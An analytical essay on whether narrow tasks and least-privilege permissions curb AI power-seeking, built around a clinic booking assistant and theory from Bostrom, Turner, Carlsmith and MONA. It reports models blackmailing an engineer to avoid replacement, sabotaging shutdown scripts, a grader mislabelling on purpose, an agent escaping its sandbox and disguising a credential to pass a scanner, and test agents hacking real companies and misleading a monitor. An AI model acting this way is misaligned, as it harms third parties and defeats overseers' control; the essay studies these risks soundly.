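*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But the Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing agents identifies approval fatigue as a real weakness, because people who see many harmless requests stop checking them. It recommends matching human review to how risky and how reversible an action is. OpenAI's Operator agent, for example, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the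 user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

### Current practice

The same companion report calls least privilege one of the clearest points of agreement in managing agents. Guidance from Singapore, the United States and China supports the principle, although the report notes that it is not yet an enforceable regulation. The report also goes beyond the traditional rule by recommending that an agent's permissions follow its current task and that any increase require explicit authorisation.

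Companies usually combine permissions with a sandbox. Anthropic found in its work on Claude Code, its coding agent, that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent can use whichever is unrestricted to get around the limit on the other. OpenAI's Codex agents start without network access and can change files only in the folder they are working on. Without such isolation, an attacker who takes over an agent may gain control of the whole computer. Huawei's cloud division describes this danger for OpenClaw, a popular agent that anyone can download.

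The companion report expects the agent's developer to build the checks, the deployer to set them for its own use, and the cloud provider to supply the isolated environment. A clinic that buys a finished booking product may never deal with the developer or the cloud provider, but it can still ask which account the product uses to open the calendar and refuse to hand over a receptionist's login.

The report's advice covers hijacked, misused and malfunctioning agents, but not agents that work exactly as built and pursue the wrong goals. The clinic's calendar functions would still block a forbidden cancellation by such an agent, because they check only whose appointment it is. That protection would last only as long as the model found no flaw in the software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during a test.

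## Does a narrow task remove the reasons to seek power?

Permissions limit the damage a model can do if it pursues the wrong goals. A narrow task might also give the model less reason to resist the people who run it, since booking an appointment requires control of little more than a calendar. But the best-known arguments about power-seeking AI use equally modest tasks as examples.

### A chess robot and a cup of coffee

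Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, deliberately picked a robot that only plays chess as his example. Being turned off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to prevent it. It would also copy itself onto other machines and take resources to play more chess. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) calls such tendencies drives and expects them in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

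Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and Bostrom argues that a few instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that doesn't value its own survival can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists.

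The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known example in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

The argument assumes an agent that makes plans and knows that people can stop it. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet this assumption, because it searches only through legal moves, and none of them affects whether it gets shut down. A booking system made of simple software would be safe for the same reason. But whatever job the clinic's model has, it can explain what an off switch is and why someone might use it.

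Simple AI systems have already learned to take control of resources without being rewarded for it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much these AIs planned, since they may have just repeated whatever had worked.

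### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It models the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states in which each action leads to another state with a known probability. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

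They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect after s, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*_R is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, and the first factor keeps the total from growing without limit. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in picks the better one, which averages 2/3.

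The main result comes from swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. If the three rewards are 5, 3 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the states. Shutdown gets the 5 in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With 1,000 other states, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in 1,001. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with enough symmetry, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, so a far-sighted optimal agent tends to avoid shutdown.

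This supports the instrumental convergence thesis, but it is weak evidence about a booking assistant. "Most" counts every way of assigning rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. A reward of 1 for a completed booking and 0 for everything else gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown before the booking and none afterwards. The theorem allows for such exceptions. It also covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

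Even within the theory, seeking power is not always optimal. In one small environment, the more powerful of two states has a power score of 3/4 against 2/3, yet with random rewards the action leading to it has only a one in three chance of being optimal. In the theory's main example, an agent that considers only the next reward is equally likely to move toward more options or fewer if the rewards are random. Short-sighted goals may therefore produce much less power-seeking than far-sighted ones.

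### When preventing a shutdown pays

A simple model shows how much the length of a task matters. Let V be the value to the agent of finishing, s the chance that someone stops it first, and c the cost of preventing that. If the agent does nothing, it can expect (1 − s)V. If it prevents the shutdown, it gets V − c. Prevention pays when V − c > (1 − s)V, which simplifies to

sV > c

If there is a 1% chance each hour that someone stops the agent, then s = 1 − 0.99^T for a task of T hours. With V set at 100, the results are:

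| Task | Chance of being stopped (s) | Most the agent would pay to prevent it (sV) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute booking | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| One hour | 1% | 1 |
| Ten hours | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| A hundred hours | 63% | 63 |

If preventing shutdown uses up 5 units of value, it is worthwhile for the ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks but not for the shorter two. Lowering the stakes has the same effect as shortening the task, because halving V halves the value the agent would give up to prevent shutdown. But prevention can still be worthwhile for the one-hour task if the agent finds a method that uses up only 0.5 units, or if finishing the task is worth 1,000, since sV is then 10.

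The model so far assumes that prevention always works and that nobody notices. Suppose instead that an attempt gets the agent shut down with probability d, and otherwise lets it run undisturbed. The agent can then expect (1 − d)V − c, so an attempt pays only when

(s − d)V > c

For the one-hour task, s is 1%, so even a 1% chance of getting caught makes an attempt pointless, however much the agent values finishing (V). For the hundred-hour task, that chance would have to be about 63%. Even weak monitoring can therefore outweigh the incentive a short task creates.

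This depends on each task being separate. If the clinic's assistant aims only to deal with the current patient, its horizon is two minutes. If it aims to keep the calendar full, someone will almost certainly interrupt it within a year, and s is close to 1. The clinic might describe both goals in nearly the same words.

A limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. In the model, any positive sV is enough when c is zero.

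All of this assumes an agent that considers seeking power. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false for a given system. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. It might never consider plans for gaining power, perhaps because training discouraged them. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but a "delicate dance", since the AI would have to keep ignoring plans it is able to recognize as useful.

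### Goals from the task and goals from training

The calculation also assumes that the agent's only goal is the one it was given. A model may have acquired other goals in training, and it would still have these after the patient has her appointment.

Carlsmith explains how this could happen even if developers reward exactly the right behaviour. Suppose they train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system could learn to look for the exit or for green arrows, and both would earn the same reward. Its behaviour would reveal which goal it had learned only when the arrow was somewhere else. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a learned goal matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it in deployment.

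Carlsmith also cites an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated agents in a world where trees offered shelter from predators. The agents became so attracted to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave the trees. Selection had favoured a preference that usually helped agents survive, and they kept it even when it was fatal.

A system prompt about bookings limits only the goal that comes from the task. If the clinic's model also has a lasting goal of its own, worth W to it, then it has reason to prevent shutdown when sW > c, with s measured over months or years rather than the two minutes each booking takes. Such a model might do its job well because good behaviour keeps it in use, so a year of accurate bookings wouldn't show that it has no such goal.

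Nobody has shown that the models clinics can rent have lasting goals of this kind. According to Carlsmith, how often training produces unintended goals is an open empirical question. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training, but behaving badly across many subjects isn't the same as having a stable goal and planning around it.

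A narrow role can still help indirectly. Carlsmith divides the practical problem into making sure that a system doesn't seek power on some set of inputs X and making sure that it receives only inputs in X. A narrow role makes X smaller. The maze system would never go wrong if people gave it only mazes with an arrow at the exit. The clinic could similarly give patients a form with fixed choices instead of a text box where they can type anything. Carlsmith warns that it is probably impossible to make deployment identical to training, partly because a deployed system has real influence, which a sophisticated enough system might notice.

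### Carlsmith on specialised systems

A more ambitious approach is to narrow what the system is good at. Carlsmith considers doing this with systems that still make plans and understand how power would help them. A system skilled in a particular kind of scientific research but not in hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy seems to him much less dangerous, and about as useful for curing cancer.

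Specialisation mainly raises c, the difficulty of avoiding shutdown. A system that can't hack or persuade anyone has few ways to prevent a shutdown, so it has more reason to cooperate, but its goals don't change. The benefit depends on which skills the system lacks. One of Carlsmith's counterexamples, a system that is good only at breaking into computers and copying itself, could easily avoid shutdown.

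He also doubts that specialised systems will always be the practical choice. They adapt less well when the work changes, and coordinating several can be harder than using one general system. A well-coordinated group might act like a single general agent anyway. Some jobs also provide too little data to learn from directly, so a system needs broad training first.

This argument gives little reassurance about the clinic's assistant as long as it runs on a frontier model, because such a model may be able to find a flaw in the calendar software, which would make its c low. Carlsmith mentions that a system with broad abilities might make strategic plans only in response to a narrow set of inputs, a possibility that fits narrow deployment better. Booking requests may not prompt any long-term planning, though the clinic would have trouble proving this.

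### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2023) argues that ability and motivation are hard to separate. He observes that the AI of the time was poor at long projects, such as large-scale engineering, and also showed little sign of wanting anything. He claims that these are more or less the same fact.

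In the post's sense, an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. The post imagines a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. We might well start to describe that blender as having a goal, though we wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. Long projects run into surprises, so succeeding at them requires finding ways around obstacles and returning to the same aim.

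The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on the post that a system good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" may be just as good at answering the same question about Y. Its skill would then work for any goal, and a user could change what it pursues by changing the prompt. He said the post moved from this harmless sense of "wanting" to a dangerous one. Arguments about AI risk depend on the dangerous sense, in which people can't control or test what an AI wants.

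Others replied by citing an earlier comment in which Soares argued that the real world is too unpredictable for a system to write out a full plan in advance, just as a chess program can't list all its moves before the game. On this view, something has to keep reacting to events, and its goals are the ones that matter. But another commenter pointed out that a user can ask for the best next action again after each event. The commenter suggested training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of work for how well it seemed to serve the final goal. The AI might then learn to produce work that the rater approves of without wanting the project's outcome.

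Christiano's argument seems stronger, at least on definitions. A system that succeeds at long tasks has wants in Soares's sense almost by definition, so having them is weak evidence that it would resist its users. Preliminary results in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* support the less controversial half of Soares's claim. Scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems. But adapting to obstacles doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task.

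The debate has mattered more in practice since 2023, because models now work alone for hours or days. If Soares is right, a model trained for such work may have persistent aims even while handling a two-minute booking, whereas Christiano's view implies that its aims come largely from the prompt and would be modest when the prompt is about bookings. This uncertainty is another reason for the clinic to choose a less capable model.

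### Goals that stop at good enough

Designers could also try to limit an AI's motivation directly. A task-directed AI has a goal limited in time, scope and effort, such as booking one appointment before noon using only the calendar. Mild optimisation means looking for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. With mild optimisation, the paperclip maker would stop once it was 99% sure it had made 32 paperclips, because further certainty would have no value under its goal.

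A 99% target gives the system no reason to keep checking once it reaches it, but doesn't rule out extreme ways of getting there. Quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2015, tries to deal with this by starting with a source of ordinary actions, such as what receptionists usually do, ranking those actions by how well they would work, and picking one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original source. If q is 1% and a receptionist would take some disastrous action once in a million times, the system would take it at most once in 10,000 times. A higher q is safer but gives worse results. The guarantee also depends on the ordinary actions being safe, and it weakens as the system makes more choices.

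Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people value. If its goal is to serve those values, it can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something wrong. Being switched off then helps it achieve its goal, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

Carlsmith mentions other options, such as penalising actions with a large impact or giving the AI goals that benefit little from extra resources. He thinks these all face the same difficulty as any other goal. Developers have to express the limit in measurable form, and the system may learn something else in training. A clinic can write "stop when the appointment is booked" in a prompt, but this doesn't make the model a mild optimiser.

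### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also avoid rewarding long-term plans in training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a way to do this called *MONA*, or "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step i that leads to the largest total

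r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step. An early action can thus earn credit for making later rewards easier to get. MONA favours the action with the largest

r^I_i + r^A_i

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training objective gives it no incentive to control later states or rewards.

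They compared the two methods in three experiments, giving both the same rewards in each:

- **Writing tests.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct, not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. It scored well in training and badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training and better on the separate tests.
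- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, and it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on decisions, and the model did about as well as is possible without it.
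- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw this happen. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

The camera experiment comes closest to showing resistance to shutdown, because the agent disables the device that would stop it. It is also the simplest experiment, and both language-model experiments had only two steps. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the length of the training horizon can cause this kind of behaviour, but weak evidence about systems that work for days.

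Approval also has to reflect whether an action looks sensible to the overseer rather than how it turned out. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The hidden signals returned, because the summary writer could earn approval by influencing that model.

MONA can't stop hacks that take one step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. A model could also try to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA also loses any strong strategy that the overseer can't understand, such as Move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

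That drawback would be small for bookings, since an overseer can easily judge whether each step makes sense and the job has no equivalent of Move 37. But the clinic would need a supplier that trained the model this way, and training only the booking stage with MONA might not be enough, because the method removes one incentive from only the training it is used for. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue hacks that this training didn't encourage. A goal from an earlier stage could therefore survive.

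## How have models with narrow tasks behaved?

Researchers have given models narrow tasks, put an obstacle in the way and recorded what the models did. In 2026, AI companies also reported cases in which a model with a narrow task took unwanted actions outside its test environment. Although the tasks were narrow, most of these models could use an email account or a whole computer, which is far more access than a clinic's booking assistant needs.

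### An email assistant about to be replaced

In 2025 Anthropic tested models in simulated companies. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that leading models under enough pressure took harmful actions to reach their goals or stay in operation. Anthropic calls this behavior agentic misalignment.

The best-known scenario, which Willison describes in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave Claude Opus 4 access to company emails. These implied that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from several developers behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%.

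If a model resists replacement only because it wants to finish its job, it should stop resisting when its successor will do the same job. Anthropic tested this in a version of its blackmail experiment where the model had no explicit goal and the emails described a successor with exactly the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the engineer, according to a passage from the study quoted in a comment on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the claim about the successor, and some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

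The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. An assistant rarely learns within a few emails that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret. The prompt's wording may matter too. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team saw self-preserving sabotage fall to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the model's goals, and that businesses almost never stress goals this way. But the same article describes an experiment without such wording in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had worked well with.

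Models may also notice that they are being tested. In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that the scenario looked like an evaluation. Every Claude model starting with Haiku 4.5 has scored a perfect zero on the blackmail test, but Anthropic didn't trust Haiku 4.5's results.

The improvement probably isn't all due to models recognising the test, because Anthropic found a plausible cause and a remedy. Nearly all of Opus 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Training an experimental model on scenarios like the test, with examples of good behaviour, lowered misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasons to those examples lowered it to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with 1/28 as much data.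 A clinic's supplier should therefore not assume that a model that behaves well in chat will behave as well once it can use a calendar.

### A job with one answer

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report a stranger failure on a much smaller task in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They asked models to read a transcript of another AI at work and label it compliant or non-compliant with its operator's instructions. Each model had no tools and gave a single reply. In all 18 transcripts, a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help maintain a surveillance system, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

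One sentence in the prompt told the grader how developers would use the label:

| Stated use of the label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" trains future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" is the label that counts against a model | 16.7% | 3.3% |

In some cases, the grader acknowledged the refusal in its reasoning but chose the wrong label to protect behaviour it considered right. With the sentence removed, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time, often because it treated an ethical refusal as a kind of compliance.

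This is some of the best evidence that a narrow task doesn't displace the values a model learned in training, because the model acted on a wider concern even though the job lasted only one reply. However, Lynch and colleagues had looked for cases that Claude models treat as morally important, and other developers' models did much better on them. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%.

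When a clearer prompt defined a refusal as non-compliant whatever its reasons, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label instead. Bookings seldom raise moral questions of this kind, but a clinic that let its assistant decide which patients get the last urgent slots would be closer to the experiment.

Lynch and colleagues also tested a much broader role, in which a model served as the main research agent on a fictional AI project it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. The other 11 models interfered covertly only once in 220 runs, although many interfered openly. Different models can evidently behave very differently in the same role. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, and the researchers had developed the scenario partly using that model.

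### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message said that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

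Palisade then tried stricter instructions, including one to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished and to put this above any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it. Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%.

The Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models didn't know which instruction came first. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model had to collect all the problems before submitting its answers. The shutdown notice arrived with the third problem, so obeying it meant losing the work. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately:

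| Version of the test | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after it submits its answers | 100% |

The model complied in 7% of runs, but it did not necessarily resist the shutdown in the other 93%. Submitting its answers early or saving them also counted as non-compliance, and these were among the most common responses. In the second version, some failures did include attempts to disable the shutdown script.

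The model's written reasoning fits the researchers' explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, its reasoning cited the need to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. With the clearer wording, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The researchers concluded that unclear priorities explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, but didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They found that Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, and accepted that a larger sample might reveal rare failures.

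Several commenters replied that the researchers had described what people worry about, a model that treats staying switched on as an instrumental goal. They argued that such a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can adopt that goal in each new conversation. They also said that an instruction about shutdown doesn't prevent other harmful shortcuts that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers answered that a goal taken from the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model has in every context, because people can limit a prompted goal in plain language.

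The commenters are right that the tests show instrumental reasoning, but the researcher's distinction matters more for narrow deployment because the clinic writes the prompt. In the last row of the table, the same model with the same instructions always accepted shutdown once its work was done, as one would expect if its only reason to resist came from the task. The clinic can also instruct the assistant to stop whenever staff ask, even halfway through a booking.

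Resistance was also far from universal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### An hour spent looking for a way out

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 provides some evidence of how models behave at real work, which tests with invented emails and trick notices don't settle. In one case, staff asked it to work on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly, and to post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted the results.

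In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI now has a monitor review the whole sequence of actions and pause the session if necessary.

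OpenAI describes these as unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal, not as signs of a separate aim. That fits both cases, but it is only partly reassuring, because a model without its own agenda can still break through a barrier if it treats the barrier as part of the problem it has to solve.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. When it replayed some of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was an attempt to get into colleagues' computing environments without a good reason. The cases show what the model could do, but OpenAI gives no overall rate, so users can't tell from them how often to expect such actions.

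### Exercises that reached real companies

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test, a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The task is bounded but not harmless. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models doing these exercises entered real systems. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions.

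Anthropic examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. They covered seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and in three of the four the trouble began after the intended route had failed:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It then found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
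- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It searched nearby addresses and broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then broke into a third party's machine.

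Anthropic considers the fourth incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, the most serious. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that check new packages. The model then used a leaked login to enter one company's live database.

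Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's behavior, but later found reasons to doubt it. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that the internet was real led the model to mention that possibility more often, but hardly changed what it did. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, and describes the model's willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task as recklessness.

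Anthropic reached much the same conclusion about motive as OpenAI. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own models, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The models' own explanations are weak evidence either way. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. Its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included and about half when it wasn't.

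The open connection was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

### Reminders and permission to stop

None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with such limits added. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, 55% when there was one step in between, and 40% when there were three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction.

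Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Once the internal research model's instructions said that it could end a broken task without a penalty, it did so in every replay within four steps of losing its target. A clinic can easily do the same with its assistant. If the calendar software fails, the assistant should be able to pass the patient to a receptionist, and its prompt should say that doing so counts as a proper result.

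### Rates in newer models

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to compare its models. In a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming and data jobs that couldn't be completed inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out about 60% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1.

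These rates are probably higher than a deployer would see, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the newer models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The second set of results is still relevant to companies outside security, because those jobs did not involve hacking.

Part of the difference between the models may come from which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained one version on some tasks that rewarded accepting failure when a job was impossible. Employees found a version without those tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released that one, a choice it now regrets.

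OpenAI also reports progress, having found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. According to Transformer, Astra also scored 0.0% on a test that tempts models to cheat on hard problems, under conditions much like those before the Hugging Face intrusion. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that intrusion, did not find such sudden drops to zero encouraging.

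His doubt seems justified, because a model can learn to pass a particular test without improving much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet Anthropic found that it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The company's pre-release tests had also not led it to expect behaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

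### Longer and broader tasks

The most direct test of narrow deployment would keep the model, the tools and the obstacle the same and change only the job. One copy might book a single appointment, another might keep a doctor's calendar full for a month, and a third might run the clinic's front office. Researchers could then count how often each overstepped its limits. None of the studies above ran such a test, and such experiments seem to be rare, if they exist at all. The maths test and the hacking exercises differ in so many ways that comparing their rates reveals almost nothing about the effect of a broader job.

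*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) keeps the model fixed while lengthening the task, but it measures how often the model succeeds rather than how often it oversteps. On tasks a robot might do, a GPT-5 model succeeded 92.6% of the time at the shortest length and 7.4% at the longest. This is indirectly relevant to overstepping because longer tasks give a model more chances to get stuck, and several of the worst actions above began when a model was stuck.

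Long runs can also weaken the limits themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes drift from the original goal from declining accuracy. It also describes how constraints can disappear without warning when software compresses a long history. Together with OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions and the fading effect of Anthropic's reminders, this is fairly good evidence that limits become less reliable as runs get longer, at least in models that haven't been trained to prevent this.

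There is less evidence on breadth. *The Horizon Gap* summarises a mathematical argument that agents with different roles may act almost alike, because their general training outweighs the few lines of prompt that set them apart. If so, calling a model a booking assistant would change its behaviour less than the clinic expects. The argument concerns groups of agents working together and rests on a simplified model of how they learn from their prompts.

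A clinic can use the evidence about run length before the question of task breadth is settled. An assistant that starts a new session for each patient always has its instructions nearby in its context, but one that manages the calendar in a single week-long run would need software that repeats its scope before each change.

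## Will narrow systems stay narrow?

If the clinic's assistant only proposes appointments, a receptionist has to confirm each one. At 30 seconds each, confirming 990 requests a day takes 8.25 hours, a full-time job. Sooner or later someone will suggest letting the assistant book on its own, and then letting it handle bills too. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern, makes the best-known case that people will give in to such pressure. Gwern argues that agents are more valuable to users than tools, and that the ability to act makes an AI more intelligent.

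### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and the machine's share becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the process can never run more than twice as fast as before.

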